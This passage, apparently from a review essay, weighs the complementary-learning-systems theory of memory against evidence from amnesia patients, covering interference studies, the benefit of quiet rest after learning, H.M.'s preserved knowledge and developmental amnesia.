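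McClelland revised the theory in 2013. He returned to the network of plants and animals and found that it could learn new facts quickly, with little interference, if they fitted what it had already learned. Facts that conflicted with its earlier learning, such as those about the penguin, still needed interleaving. Kumaran and colleagues included this change when they updated the theory.

The one-unit network shows why the fit matters. Its old output fell from 1 to 0.25 when the new input required the opposite answer. If the new input requires the same answer, the unit already outputs 0.5 for it, so the correction is much smaller. The old output then rises from 1 to 1.25 and stays positive.

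The revision explains the rats' behaviour, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Whenever someone learns a fact quickly without forgetting anything, a defender can say that the fact must have fitted what the person already knew. To avoid this, researchers need to decide how well the new material fits before they measure forgetting.

Cheng objects more broadly that the hippocampus and the cortex do not differ fundamentally in how fast they learn or how stable their memories are. Some people with hippocampal damage have reportedly learned faces or associations after a single exposure, and others have learned words by fast mapping, in which they infer which unfamiliar object a new name refers to. Cheng asks why, if their cortex did this learning, it did not suffer catastrophic interference.

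Some of these people may have had enough working hippocampus left to learn with. The new material may have fitted their knowledge, or there may have been too little of it to do much damage. The researchers could not have noticed a loss unless they also tested related knowledge that the patients already had.

Studies of healthy people give some support to the idea that the cortex learns more slowly than the hippocampus. Someone who learns an invented word like "cathedruke" should take slightly longer to recognise "cathedral", because two known words now begin with the same sounds. According to *A complementary systems account of word learning* (Davis and Gaskell, 2009), people can remember a new word straight away, but it starts to compete with familiar words only after a period of consolidation. In brain scans, the response of the hippocampus changed during the initial learning, but the cortex's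 response to the new words came to resemble its response to real words only after a night had passed.

These findings about how new words join the existing vocabulary fit a division between fast and slow learning, but they don't show that learning a new word faster would have damaged old ones. Sleep experiments are also hard to interpret, because people who sleep between two tests often take them at different times of day from people who stay awake, and keeping people up all night has effects of its own.

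More direct evidence that focused learning can harm the cortex comes from work on movement. McClelland and colleagues cite findings that Michael Merzenich told them about in January 1995. Highly repetitive practice of one task made neurons in the sensory cortex respond much more alike, and the affected limb lost its coordination. Both monkeys and people improved after physical therapy that mixed different exercises. These results closely resemble those of the penguin simulation, but the loss took a great deal of practice and affected the control of a limb, so we can infer little from it about whether learning one fact can erase another.

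### Could one system do both jobs?

The argument for two systems also assumes that no single system could learn quickly, generalise and remember. In *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024) suggest that early networks failed to do all three because they were too small. The researchers trained networks on ten examples that combined a general rule with random details, and then on a second set. The networks had 0.5, 1, 10 or 100 times as many hidden units as needed to memorise the examples.

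Networks of the two larger sizes learned both the rule and the details of each example better, and remembered more of both after the second round of training. The conflict between learning rules and remembering examples therefore depends partly on network size, so a brain with billions of neurons might suffer less interference than a small simulation suggests.

The paper does not show that size alone would be enough to protect earlier knowledge. The larger networks retained more, but not everything, even though they had only ten examples to retain. The paper is also unclear about whether the second round used the same inputs as the first. Its equations suggest that the inputs were new, which would make the task easier than the A–B, A–C design, where McCloskey and Cohen found that extra hidden units did not help.

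A single large system would also fail to explain amnesia. People with hippocampal damage still have most of their cortex, yet they have great trouble learning new facts. Something other than size must limit how fast the cortex can learn these facts, or stop it from learning them without the hippocampus.

### What should happen when the hippocampus is damaged?

If the theory is right, people who lose the hippocampus should keep most of their older knowledge, because the cortex already holds it, but should learn new facts slowly, over many repetitions. In the bird example, a connection needs about 160 repetitions to move 80% of the way to a new value at the low learning rate (0.01), but only three at the high rate (0.5). In Davis and Gaskell's account, new facts also reach the cortex of healthy people as they learn, but each exposure changes the cortex very little.

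Slow learning would be safe only if the person also kept encountering the old material. Someone who practises a new fact a few times a week, and otherwise talks and reads as usual, gets this interleaved training naturally. If they practised only the new fact, they could lose related knowledge even at a low learning rate.

The theory predicts that if the cortex were made to learn quickly without the hippocampus, new material would overwrite the old. Three lessons at the high rate would leave only an eighth of what the connection held before. The damage should be greatest to knowledge that resembles the new material but conflicts with it. Learning that an unfamiliar bird flies should do little harm to what a person knows about robins, but learning that it swims and cannot fly might do a lot.

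Under this theory, people with amnesia will not necessarily lose old knowledge when they try to learn. Someone who learns nothing has changed few connections in the cortex, so failing to learn may protect what they already know. McClelland and colleagues suggest that the areas around the hippocampus may learn at an intermediate speed, so a person whose damage spares those areas may learn some things fairly quickly without putting much older knowledge at risk.

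A fair test therefore needs people with severe damage to both the hippocampus and the areas around it. They would have to learn new material quickly, in a block, and the material would have to conflict with something they had already been shown to know. If they learned it and kept the old knowledge, that would be evidence against the theory.

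## What does interference do to people with amnesia?

Winocur and Weiskrantz (1976), in *An Investigation of Paired-Associate Learning in Amnesic Patients*, found a way for people with severe amnesia to learn a list of word pairs in a few minutes. They then tried to teach the same people new answers to the same cues. The patients kept giving the first answers and could not learn the new ones. If new learning overwrites old learning in a damaged memory system, the first answers should have disappeared.

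The five patients had normal intelligence but could not recall day-to-day events. Three had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by heavy drinking and a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). One had had encephalitis (inflammation of the brain), and the fifth probably had too. Korsakoff's syndrome mainly damages the thalamus and the mammillary bodies, which are connected to the hippocampus but separate from it, so the study could not isolate the role of the hippocampus.

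People with amnesia learn very few pairs of unrelated words, so Winocur and Weiskrantz used pairs with related meanings, such as "calm–tranquil". Each person read a list of 12 pairs aloud up to four times, at two seconds a pair. A minute later, they saw the first word of each pair and tried to give the second. After four readings, the patients made an average of 2.2 errors and the controls 1.5, which was not a statistically significant difference.

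About half an hour later, everyone saw a second list with the same cues and new answers, such as "calm–peaceful". They then had up to nine attempts, and the experimenter gave the right answer after every response. The controls made an average of 12 errors in total. The patients made 67, and they did no better on the last three attempts than on the first three. About 70% of their errors were answers from the first list, as when they kept saying "tranquil" for "calm" despite being corrected. Rhyming pairs gave the same result.

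The patients' first answers persisted and blocked the new ones, which is an extreme form of proactive interference. This is the reverse of what happened in McCloskey and Cohen's network, where new learning overwrote the old.

### When the old answers stop intruding

Four of the patients learned pairs such as "silent–quiet" and then a second list of unrelated pairs, such as "silent–yellow". This time, only about 14% of their errors were the old answer to the cue, so they were not simply repeating themselves. They still failed to learn the new pairs, but unrelated pairs were too hard for them even without an earlier list. Another 23% of their errors were first-list words that belonged to other cues, so the first list still caused some interference.

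Changing the rule between the lists helped more. When the first list consisted of rhymes and the second of words with related meanings, the patients made fewer errors as they practised the second list, and they did no worse on it than when they had learned no first list. The old answers interfered most when they fitted the new task as well as the right answers did.

Memories of the first list also interfered less as they faded. When one patient waited two hours between the lists instead of half an hour, errors on the second list fell by more than half, and so did the number of those errors that were answers from the first list. This is only one patient, but the result suggests that the interference depended on how well the patient still remembered the first list.

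Winocur and Weiskrantz also tested whether studying the second list interfered with memory for the first, by asking the patients to recall the first list again afterward. The patients now made 7.6 errors out of 12, at least four more than before. Without a second list, their recall hardly changed over the same half hour, so the new list must have caused the loss.

That loss was large. The patients gave only 4.4 correct answers, and guessing could explain many of those. When two patients free-associated to the cues from a typical list, each produced three of its answers. But most of the errors on the first list were words from the second. The patients had given about six words from the first list when tested on the second, and they gave nearly six from the second when tested on the first. They seem to have had words from both lists in mind without knowing which list each came from. The researchers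 didn't test recognition or relearning, which could have shown how much else remained.

It is also unclear what kind of memory the patients were using. "Tranquil" is a natural response to "calm", and people who have seen it recently are more likely to think of it, even if they don't remember seeing it. This effect, called priming, often survives in amnesia. Winocur and Weiskrantz showed that the patients were not just guessing, since they usually got nine or ten answers right instead of three, but that does not rule out priming. If priming produced most of the answers, we can learn little about declarative memory from their persistence. The learning also did not last. Four patients who practised a list until they made no more than three errors could recall only 3.5 of the 12 words a week later.

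### Is interference the cause of amnesia?

The results supported a theory that Weiskrantz had been developing with Elizabeth Warrington. In 1968, they had reported that patients trying to recall one list sometimes produced words from earlier lists, as Talmi, Caplan and colleagues (2015) note in *Long-Term Recency in Anterograde Amnesia*. Because those earlier words must still have been in memory, Warrington and Weiskrantz argued that people with amnesia can store new experiences but have trouble retrieving them because other memories interfere. The patients did much better when the test reduced this interference, sometimes as well as the controls.

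If the theory had been right, patients with amnesia would have kept too many competing memories to find the one they needed, which is almost the opposite of catastrophic interference.

Warrington and Weiskrantz gave up the theory in 1978 after another experiment with two lists. Each word in the second list began with the same three letters as a word in the first, and those letters served as the cue. The old words should have caused most trouble on the first attempt at the second list, before anyone had practised it much, but the patients did about as well as the controls on that attempt. They fell behind later, when the controls improved and the patients did not. Difficulty in learning the new words would explain this pattern more easily than unusually strong competition from the old ones.

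This does not mean that retrieval is normal in amnesia. *Part-List Cuing in Amnesic Patients* questions the assumption behind concluding from interference experiments that patients have no major retrieval deficit. Retrieval can fail in other ways, such as when healthy people are shown some of the words on a list, which usually makes the rest harder to recall.

*Rate of Forgetting in Amnesia* also argues against interference as the cause. The researchers matched how well patients and controls remembered short passages of prose after 15 seconds. Over the next ten minutes, the patients' free recall declined faster than the controls', but their recognition declined at the normal rate for up to an hour. A further experiment suggested that excessive sensitivity to interference was unlikely to explain the faster forgetting, and the paper favours a fault in storage. Any such fault did not erase the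 passages, because the patients could still recognise material that they had trouble recalling.

Strong interference can also be a consequence of poor memory. A healthy person who thinks of "tranquil" can often reject it by remembering that it came from the earlier list, but someone who has forgotten studying that list can't do this. Winocur and Weiskrantz suggested that patients might be poor at telling when or in what context they had learned something. This would explain why the patients mixed up the two lists in both directions. It would also explain why a change of rule helped, since the new rule let them reject old answers without remembering where those answers came from.

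The evidence favours this second explanation for lists that share cues. Interference can stop a patient from learning a new answer, but it seems to come largely from an underlying difficulty with remembering.

### Weaker memories, weaker interference

If old answers block new ones only when people still remember them, patients who learn the first set poorly should have little trouble with the second. A test of spatial memory in Korsakoff's syndrome supports this. In *Forgetting the new locations of one's keys*, Postma, Morel and colleagues (2018) showed 18 patients and 19 matched controls ten everyday objects on a screen for 30 seconds. Participants tried to put the objects back in their original places, then saw the same objects in new places and tried to reproduce the new arrangement. They did this with seven sets of objects.

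Both groups placed the objects less accurately the second time, but the patients' errors increased by only 14.3% from their first attempt, compared with 37.6% for the controls. The researchers concluded that greater sensitivity to interference did not cause the patients' poor spatial memory.

The percentages may overstate the patients' resistance to interference. Their first attempts were already poor, so the same increase in distance was a smaller percentage of their errors. In millimetres, the effect did not differ significantly between the groups. Some patients also started close to chance, about 92 mm of error per object, and could not have done much worse. Postma and colleagues point out that the average patient could have. A 37% increase would have left the patients' errors just below chance.

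People who did well on the first arrangement generally suffered more interference from it. Postma and colleagues caution that this correlation is partly built into the calculation, because the interference score is itself calculated from the score for the first arrangement. They propose giving patients more practice with the first arrangement to see whether interference rises to the normal level or above it. Winocur and Weiskrantz had done something similar with words. Their patients learned the first list about as well as the controls did, but it interfered with the second list far more than it did for the controls.

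Even the patients retained some memory of the old arrangement. When they tried to reproduce the new one, they put objects closer to their old positions than they would have by chance, and this bias was about as large as the controls'. Postma and colleagues think the bias was probably unconscious.

Other experiments have found more interference in patients than in controls. Postma and colleagues describe a 1980 study by Marcel Kinsbourne and Gordon Winocur in which people with Korsakoff's syndrome had particular trouble when a second list gave new answers to old cues. They also describe a 1995 experiment with rearranged objects, much like their own, in which earlier locations interfered more in people with damage to the medial temporal lobe or the prefrontal cortex than in controls. Prefrontal damage could make it harder to choose between competing answers even if storage is intact. Much of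 the disagreement between studies may come from differences in where the damage was and how well people learned the first set.

### Ten minutes of quiet

All of these experiments used new material that shared cues with the old. Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, questions whether the A–B, A–C design captures the most important part of forgetting. After meeting a new neighbour, for example, someone is more likely to cook dinner than to learn a second name for the same person. For people with amnesia, even an unrelated activity such as cooking may cause severe forgetting.

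Nelson Cowan, Nicoletta Beschin and Sergio Della Sala tested this idea in 2004, in an experiment described in *Should we all just take 10?*, a meta-analysis of similar studies (Parra, Zhang and Radvansky, 2026). Six people with amnesia from various causes and six controls listened to lists of words or to stories, then spent ten minutes or an hour either taking psychological tests or resting quietly in a dark room. Both groups remembered more after resting than after the tests, so the passage of time alone could not explain the patients' forgetting.

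Many later studies tested people with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, who have poor memory but otherwise largely normal thinking. The condition is often an early stage of Alzheimer's disease. *Insights into spared memory capacity in amnestic MCI and Alzheimer's Disease* (Dewar, Pesallaccia and colleagues, 2012) reports that in earlier work, such patients remembered about 10% of what they had learned when the interval before the test was busy and 55% when it was quiet. Some individuals remembered nothing after the busy interval but everything after the quiet one.

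Dewar and colleagues then tested 25 people with the impairment, 17 with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease and 25 healthy controls. Everyone heard 15 words and immediately recalled as many as they could. For the next ten minutes, they either rested alone in a darkened room or named pictures of animals and everyday objects. Then came a second recall test. Converted from percentages to words, the average scores were:

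| Group | Recalled at once | After ten minutes' rest | After ten minutes' picture naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cognitive impairment | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Healthy controls | 7.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

Patients with mild cognitive impairment kept nearly two-thirds of their words after resting, but only about a tenth after naming pictures. Even with rest, they did worse than the controls, who kept about 90% of theirs, and they had recalled fewer words to begin with. Interference can therefore explain only part of the patients' poor memory.

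Three of the 25 people with mild cognitive impairment and three of the 17 with Alzheimer's disease did not benefit from rest, recalling nothing after either interval. The benefit also shrank as the disease progressed. Among patients whose impairment developed into Alzheimer's disease within two years, retention after rest fell by an average of about 40 percentage points, excluding three who had scored zero at the start. It did not fall significantly in those whose impairment remained stable. Alzheimer's disease gradually damages the medial temporal lobe, so the benefit may depend on how much of that region still works. However, Dewar and colleagues did not measure the damage.

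*Profound retroactive interference in anterograde amnesia* (Dewar, Della Sala and colleagues, 2010) tested whether material very unlike the words would also interfere. Parra and colleagues report that rest helped the ten patients in that study but made no significant difference to the controls, whose scores may already have been close to perfect.

Across 16 results from patients, Parra and colleagues found a very large average benefit of 1.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 for healthy older adults and 0.20 for younger and middle-aged adults. The figure for patients is the least certain. There were signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with small or negative results may have gone unpublished. The patient studies averaged only 14 participants, and the more recent ones found smaller benefits. They also mixed people with quite different conditions. But the average benefit increased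 when Parra and colleagues removed two outlying results.

### Why might rest help?

Silent rehearsal does not seem to explain why rest helps, either in people with amnesia or in healthy adults. It is difficult to keep repeating words for an hour, or to rehearse a whole story. Dewar and colleagues looked separately at the first list, when the patients did not know that there would be a second test and had little reason to rehearse. Those who rested still remembered far more than those who named pictures. For healthy adults, *Autobiographical Thinking Interferes with Episodic Memory Consolidation* reports that only a few people thought about the words while resting, and that leaving them out did not change the results.

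An experiment that Dewar and others published in 2009 is harder still to explain by rehearsal. Twelve people with amnestic mild cognitive impairment learned lists of words and recalled them again nine minutes later. They spent three of those minutes naming pictures and the other six resting. Only the timing of the pictures varied:

| When patients named pictures | Words retained |
|---|---|
| First three minutes | 10% |
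| Middle three minutes | 20% |
| Last three minutes | 48% |

All 12 patients did better when the pictures came last than when they came first. If the patients had been remembering the words by silently repeating them, three minutes of naming pictures aloud should have made them forget the words whenever it came.

Dewar and colleagues attribute the pattern to consolidation, the process that gradually makes a new memory more stable. In their account, a new activity does most damage in the first few minutes, while the memory is still fragile. They suggest that brain damage either leaves the consolidation system able to handle only a little material at a time or removes a mechanism that normally limits how much enters it. Either fault would make patients vulnerable to interference, which then makes them forget more.

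Competition at recall is another possible explanation. Dewar and colleagues think it unlikely because the picture names were so different from the words, and because few patients gave a picture name by mistake (only two of the 25 with mild cognitive impairment). But wrong answers are an imperfect measure of competition, as the debate over Melton and Irwin's experiment showed.

The timing of the pictures could also have affected how easily patients could tell the words apart from their other memories. According to temporal distinctiveness theory, a memory is easier to retrieve if nothing similar happened close to it in time. The pictures followed the words either immediately or after six quiet minutes, so the theory predicts the same pattern as consolidation without assuming that the memory grew stronger.

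Rest before learning can help distinguish between the two theories, because it should make a memory more distinct but cannot help to consolidate something a person has not yet learned. McGhee (2019), in *A critical evaluation of interference-based accounts of forgetting*, reports that patients remembered more of a story if they rested after hearing it, but that resting beforehand did not help by itself. McGhee concluded that consolidation was the better explanation, although the same patients did especially badly when they were busy both before and after the story. Parra and colleagues, however, interpret a 2020 paper by McGhee and others as showing that one quiet interval was enough, even if it came before learning. They add that the finding may reflect measurement error, since healthy people showed no such effect.

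If consolidation explains the benefit of reducing interference, the benefit should last. In *Minimising interference with early consolidation boosts 7-day retention in amnesic patients* (2014), people with amnestic mild cognitive impairment or mild Alzheimer's disease still showed the benefit a week later. But Parra and colleagues describe a study of stroke survivors in which a benefit seen after 15 to 30 minutes had disappeared within a week.

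The effect of timing has not always appeared either. *Differential Effect of Retroactive Interference on Object and Spatial Memory* found none in memory for objects and places. That study used a different interfering task and divided the interval into two six-minute blocks instead of three shorter ones, so it does not directly contradict the studies that found the effect. Consolidation is still the best single explanation of the results with words, but those results do not rule out a contribution from distinctiveness.

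McGhee also found that rest doesn't help with every kind of amnesia. Healthy volunteers who took benzodiazepines, sedatives that can temporarily impair memory, recalled less of a story they heard afterwards. Resting after the story did not reduce their forgetting.

### Can new memories survive a busy interval?

Talmi and colleagues showed that mental effort after learning does not always erase what a patient with amnesia has just learned. They tested nine people whose amnesia had several causes, including encephalitis, burst aneurysms and a head injury. In the most demanding version, the patients studied nine words and did mental arithmetic before and after each one. They then did another half-minute of arithmetic before trying to recall the list.

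The patients recalled fewer words than the controls, but both groups remembered the last few words better than those in the middle, by about the same amount. The patients were also as likely as the controls to begin with the last word. They recalled less well than the controls only after the first word they recalled. Talmi and colleagues suggest that saying one word may have made it harder for the patients to retrieve the others.

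A less formal test covered a longer period. The patients heard a familiar song after each list, and at the end of the session the researchers unexpectedly asked them to name the songs. Every patient could name at least one. Although they had taken another memory test since the last song, they named 44% of the last two songs, but only 11% of those from the middle.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any new activity stops patients from keeping a memory. But the patients recalled so few words after the arithmetic that differences between conditions would be hard to detect. They also solved fewer problems than the controls, so the two groups may not have faced the same amount of interference. The songs were already familiar, and hearing them could have made their titles come to mind through priming. Some patients said they could not remember hearing any songs.

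In *Amnesia, rehearsal, and temporal distinctiveness models of recall*, Brown, Della Sala and colleagues discuss why patients tend to remember the end of a list much better than the beginning. Researchers have usually taken this as evidence that amnesia spares a separate short-term memory. But healthy people often rehearse the first words on a list, which could explain part of their advantage over patients. The arithmetic results suggest that short-term memory is not the whole explanation, since half a minute of mental arithmetic should have cleared it.

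### How this differs from a network

The loss after picture naming is closer to catastrophic interference than any result from the A–B, A–C experiments with patients. It was abrupt and nearly total, and the same people remembered much more when they rested instead, so picture naming must have contributed to it. However, they lost a handful of words that they had heard once, a few minutes earlier, rather than well-practised material like the sums in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment.

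The mechanism also seems different. Interference in the one-unit network depended on shared features. Naming a picture of a chair made patients forget most of the words on the list, even though it didn't teach them a new answer to any of those words.

In larger networks, unrelated items can still interfere with each other because many items activate the same hidden units. Damage to the hippocampus might similarly reduce pattern separation, so that a picture and a word activate many of the same neurons. This could explain why unrelated material interferes, but not why a delay protects the words. A six-minute pause between two lessons would not change how much of the first lesson a network lost, because its weights change only during training. In the 2009 experiment, however, patients retained almost five times as much when the pictures came after six minutes of rest. To reproduce this, a network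 would need a process that kept strengthening or separating its memories during the pause, such as the replay in simulations of sleep.

It is also unclear whether picture naming erased the words or only made them harder to recall. All 16 patient results in the meta-analysis by Parra and colleagues came from free recall. Patients who recall no words after naming pictures might still recognise several of them, or relearn them faster than new ones.

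## Why does old knowledge survive in amnesia, and can new facts be added?

In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the medial temporal lobe from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., formed almost no new declarative memories afterwards. He could still hold a conversation, name objects and answer questions about facts he had learned before the operation. This is puzzling if the hippocampus keeps new learning from overwriting knowledge in the cortex, because Molaison lived for another 55 years without that protection.

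### What H.M. still knew

Kensinger, Ullman and Corkin (2001), in *Bilateral medial temporal lobe damage does not affect lexical or grammatical processing*, compared H.M.'s later scores with those from before his operation. He took the Information, Comprehension, Similarities and Vocabulary parts of a standard intelligence test 20 times between 1953 and 2000. His performance was consistent and gave no sign that he was losing words. On separate tests of vocabulary and grammar, he did as well as people of similar age and education.

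Few patients were tested before their injury, so researchers usually have to assume that a patient once knew as much as the controls. H.M.'s results don't require that assumption, and they cover 47 years. However, a short vocabulary test samples only a tiny part of what an adult knows.

Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, argue that such tests are too coarse, because many were designed to detect severe language problems. H.M. named pictures normally in sets of 42, 96 and 105. But when Dawood and others showed 1,458 photographs to patients with hippocampal damage, the patients named fewer correctly than controls did. They were also more likely to give a general name, such as "bird" for a cardinal. When Klooster and Duff asked patients to list the features of common words such as "shirt", they listed about half as many as controls did, although they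 rated the words as just as familiar.

The shorter lists may not mean that the patients had lost knowledge. A healthy person asked about shirts can think of particular shirts and the occasions for wearing them, which is much harder for someone with amnesia. This explanation works less well for Klooster and Duff's finding that the patients were also worse at picking out synonyms from a printed list. But *Semantic knowledge in patient H.M. and other patients* (Schmolck, Kensinger and colleagues, 2002) found that two patients with damage limited to the hippocampal formation performed much like controls on 13 tests of general knowledge.

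H.M. may have lost some uncommon words. *H.M., Word Knowledge, and Aging* reports a deficit for rare words but not for common ones, and attributes it to age and disuse. In this account, links to rarely used words weaken with age in everyone, but healthy people relearn the words when they meet them again and people with amnesia cannot. Overwriting by new learning could produce the same pattern, though, because frequent use would repair the common words. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether the words H.M. lost were the ones most similar to words he had encountered since 1953.

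H.M.'s older memories of public life also seem to have survived. Marslen-Wilson and Teuber's data from the 1970s appeared to show that he remembered the distant past better than more recent decades. Ketonis, McClelland and colleagues (2024), in *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, point out that his poor scores were for the years after his operation, when he could hardly form new memories. The data show no loss for the years before the operation.

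That is evidence that old knowledge survives, but it is a problem for one part of the two-system theory. If memories take years to reach the cortex, H.M. should have lost some from shortly before his operation. Ketonis and colleagues reanalysed data from a wider set of patients, and 68% of the decade-by-decade data did not show the better survival of older memories that the standard account predicts. The cases that did show it tended to involve damage to the hippocampus and temporal lobes.

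### Too slow to overwrite?

According to the theory, old knowledge survives in amnesia because the cortex changes too little with each experience to overwrite much. A 1988 experiment gives some idea of how slowly H.M. learned. John Gabrieli, Suzanne Corkin and Neal Cohen tried to teach him eight rare words, including "quotidian" and "manumit". Duff and colleagues report that healthy people learned the words in an average of 7.3 trials. H.M. had learned none of them when the researchers stopped after 20. They estimated that he would have needed 335, about 46 times as many as healthy people did.

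But slow learning alone cannot explain 47 years of stability. If 335 lessons could teach H.M. a new meaning, a similar number of contrary lessons should replace an old one, which would take less than a year at one lesson a day.

Everyday English rarely contradicted what H.M. knew. People around him went on using "shirt" to mean what it had meant before 1953, which gave him something like interleaved training. His stable vocabulary is therefore fairly weak evidence for the theory.

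This reasoning also risks being circular. If the survival of old knowledge is the only evidence that the cortex learns slowly, it cannot also confirm the theory. H.M.'s failure to learn rare words is separate evidence, but he might have failed because his cortex could not learn such facts at all, whereas under the theory it should learn them eventually, given enough repetition.

Facts that changed after the operation would make a harder test. Suppose H.M. knew a country's name in 1953 and the country later changed it. He would then have heard the new name often and the old one rarely. If his cortex learned slowly, the old name should have faded over the years as the new one became stronger. If it learned nothing, he should have kept giving the old name.

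### Hundreds of repetitions

Stephan Hamann and Larry Squire tried to teach patients 40 three-word sentences, such as "medicine cured hiccup", and asked them to supply the last word. Duff and colleagues report that the patients' scores rose from zero to 19%, while controls reached more than 75%. One patient, E.P., learned nothing. He had lost nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides and had no detectable memory for events in his life.

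Peter Bayley and Squire later gave E.P. much more practice with similar sentences. This time he made progress, but he needed 48 trials to learn what controls learned in four. Bayley and Squire concluded that what E.P. had learned was not declarative memory. His knowledge was tied to the wording he had practised, and he did not seem to be aware of having it.

H.M. also learned a little from everyday life. In *Evidence for Semantic Learning in Profound Amnesia*, O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin (2004) tested his knowledge of people who had become famous after his operation. He knew something about a fraction of the people the controls knew, but his knowledge was patchy. For example, he might recognize a name as famous without knowing whether it belonged to a man or a woman.

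A vague sense of familiarity may be the first thing a slow-learning cortex acquires. *New semantic learning in patients with large medial temporal lobe lesions* (2008) describes two patients who had previously shown no knowledge of facts and faces from after their injuries. When they took tests that they could pass by choosing whichever word, face or object seemed familiar, they showed some learning, although they scored well below the controls. This fits Davis and Gaskell's account, in which each exposure also changes the cortex slightly.

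### Keeping wrong answers out

K.C., a Canadian man with severe amnesia after a motorcycle accident, could no longer recall any event from his life. In 1991, Endel Tulving, Gordon Hayman and Carol Macdonald reported that he could still learn new general knowledge. They suggested that this ability might be partly or even wholly preserved, but Duff and colleagues object that the experiments had no control group.

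In 1993, Hayman, Macdonald and Tulving taught K.C. unusual definitions of words. They varied how often he studied them and how many competing answers he was likely to think of, either from associations he already had or from other answers in the experiment. He learned more when he studied the definitions more often and had fewer competing answers. This fits the experiments with word lists, in which patients kept giving old answers to familiar cues.

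A patient's own mistakes can also compete with the right answer. In 1994, Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson compared two ways of teaching words to people with amnesia. In one, people saw the first two letters and guessed the word before hearing the answer. In the other, they heard the answer at once, so they could not guess wrongly. Preventing errors helped the patients much more than it helped the controls. For someone who cannot remember that a guess was wrong, making it may simply bring it to mind more easily the next time.

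Elizabeth Glisky and colleagues had already developed a method that reduces errors by giving learners as many letters of the answer as they need, then gradually removing them. Their patients learned computer terms this way but often could not produce them when the wording of the definition changed. Butters, Glisky and Schacter (1993), in *Transfer of new learning in memory-impaired patients*, tested whether too much repetition had made the knowledge rigid.

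Six patients and six controls learned the names of business documents from descriptions, in lists of 16. They practised one list until they knew about half of it, another until they got everything right once, and a third for ten more trials after that. The researchers then reworded the descriptions, changing "work on a new endeavor", for instance, to "effort" on "a new enterprise". The table shows how many of the answers people had learned they could still give:

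| Amount of practice | Trials needed: patients | Trials needed: controls | Answers kept after rewording: patients | Answers kept after rewording: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half correct | 8.5 | 1.5 | 56% | 87% |
| All correct once | 24.5 | 6.2 | 89% | 95% |
| All correct, plus ten trials | 28.5 + 10 | 6.0 + 10 | 95% | 100% |

More practice made the patients' knowledge more flexible, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that repetition gave patients time to connect the new terms with what they already knew about business. Their earlier patients had known almost nothing about computers, so they had less to connect new terms to.

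The patients varied widely around these averages. Two had only mild memory problems, while the two with severe problems took 73 and 41 trials to get the third list right. Rewording a sentence is also a modest test of flexibility, and differences are hard to detect when scores are near 100%. Still, people with amnesia from several causes learned 16 facts perfectly and could use most of them outside the exact sentences they had studied.

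### Learning at a normal rate

In one experiment that Duff and colleagues describe, four patients with hippocampal damage learned new labels as quickly as healthy people. Each patient sat across a low barrier from a friend or spouse and described 12 abstract figures so that the partner could put them in the right order. Over repeated rounds, the descriptions shrank to short labels such as "siesta man", for a figure that looked like someone lying against a tree. Patients and controls became faster at the same rate. The patients still used their labels after six months, and one still did after two years.

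Gaskell (2024), in *EPS mid-career prize*, explains this with the revised two-system theory, in which the cortex can learn quickly if new material fits existing knowledge. A patient who sees a sleeping man in the figure needs only a small adjustment to connect the two.

A later experiment gives this explanation some independent support. When the partners made up the labels and the patients had to match them to the figures, the patients learned little. The partners' labels presumably seemed arbitrary to them. Both experiments used the same kind of figures, so difficulty learning about shapes cannot explain the difference. However, describing a figure and understanding someone else's description are different tasks. A patient can also invent "siesta man" again each time by looking at the figure, so some of the apparent memory for labels may have been the patient reaching the same description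 again.

### Growing up with a damaged hippocampus

Jon lost much of his hippocampus as a newborn because his brain was short of oxygen. As an adult, he often travelled to a laboratory in London and took a lift up from the underground station. One day the lift was broken, and he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he told the researchers he had taken the lift, because he always did. He did not remember the climb, but he knew how his journey normally went.

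Jon has developmental amnesia, a severe difficulty remembering events that results from hippocampal damage early in life. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes 18 people with the condition. Their average IQ was 95, against a population average of 100, but they averaged only 61 on a memory scale, compared with 108 for matched controls. They still did very well on two tests of word knowledge. Unlike H.M., they had learned nearly all their vocabulary after the injury.

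But they do not learn facts normally in the laboratory. John Gardiner and colleagues taught Jon and eight university students new facts. The students could reliably recall the facts after three trials. After six, Jon could recall only half, and he sometimes missed a fact he had got right on the previous trial. Twelve weeks after the first session, Jon recalled 17% of the facts from that session and the students recalled 20%. For facts from a second session, the figures were 33% and 41%.

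The students lost most of their early lead because they forgot material, not because Jon caught up. They probably forgot it because they had relied partly on memories of the lessons themselves. Comparing one person with eight could also miss a moderate difference. But Jon's results show that facts learned slowly can last for weeks while a person goes on learning other things.

Another experiment found the same slow learning and good retention. Three people with developmental amnesia, including Jon, studied written passages six times. By the third trial, they scored about 35% on questions about the content, and then they stopped improving. A week later, they scored about the same, whereas the controls had lost about ten percentage points. The patients got more than 80% right on a recognition test.

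In an unpublished follow-up, Elward, Vargha-Khadem and others added videos to the passages and gave people multiple-choice questions after each viewing. Four patients later answered 85% of the same questions correctly without the choices. The videos may explain some of the improvement, but seeing the correct answer among the options could also have helped, as it does in errorless learning. The patients still had great difficulty when the researchers asked them simply to say what they remembered.

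Duff and colleagues argue that comparing vocabulary with memory for events is unfair, because a standard memory test covers something the person has just encountered once, while a vocabulary test covers words they have heard for years. When researchers taught new facts to people with developmental amnesia, the results looked much like those of adults with amnesia. Their knowledge may also differ subtly. One patient listed as many features of things as controls did, but fewer of them concerned where things are found, such as the fact that squid live in the ocean.

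These objections give reason to doubt that people with developmental amnesia learn normally, but not that they learn a great deal. P.S., who lost part of her hippocampus at 40, kept her old vocabulary but was poor at learning new words and the names of people who became famous afterwards. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganise itself to learn facts without relying much on the hippocampus. As of their review, however, nobody had compared patients whose amnesia began in childhood with those whose amnesia began in adulthood on the same tasks while accounting for the extent of their damage.

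### How much hippocampus is left?

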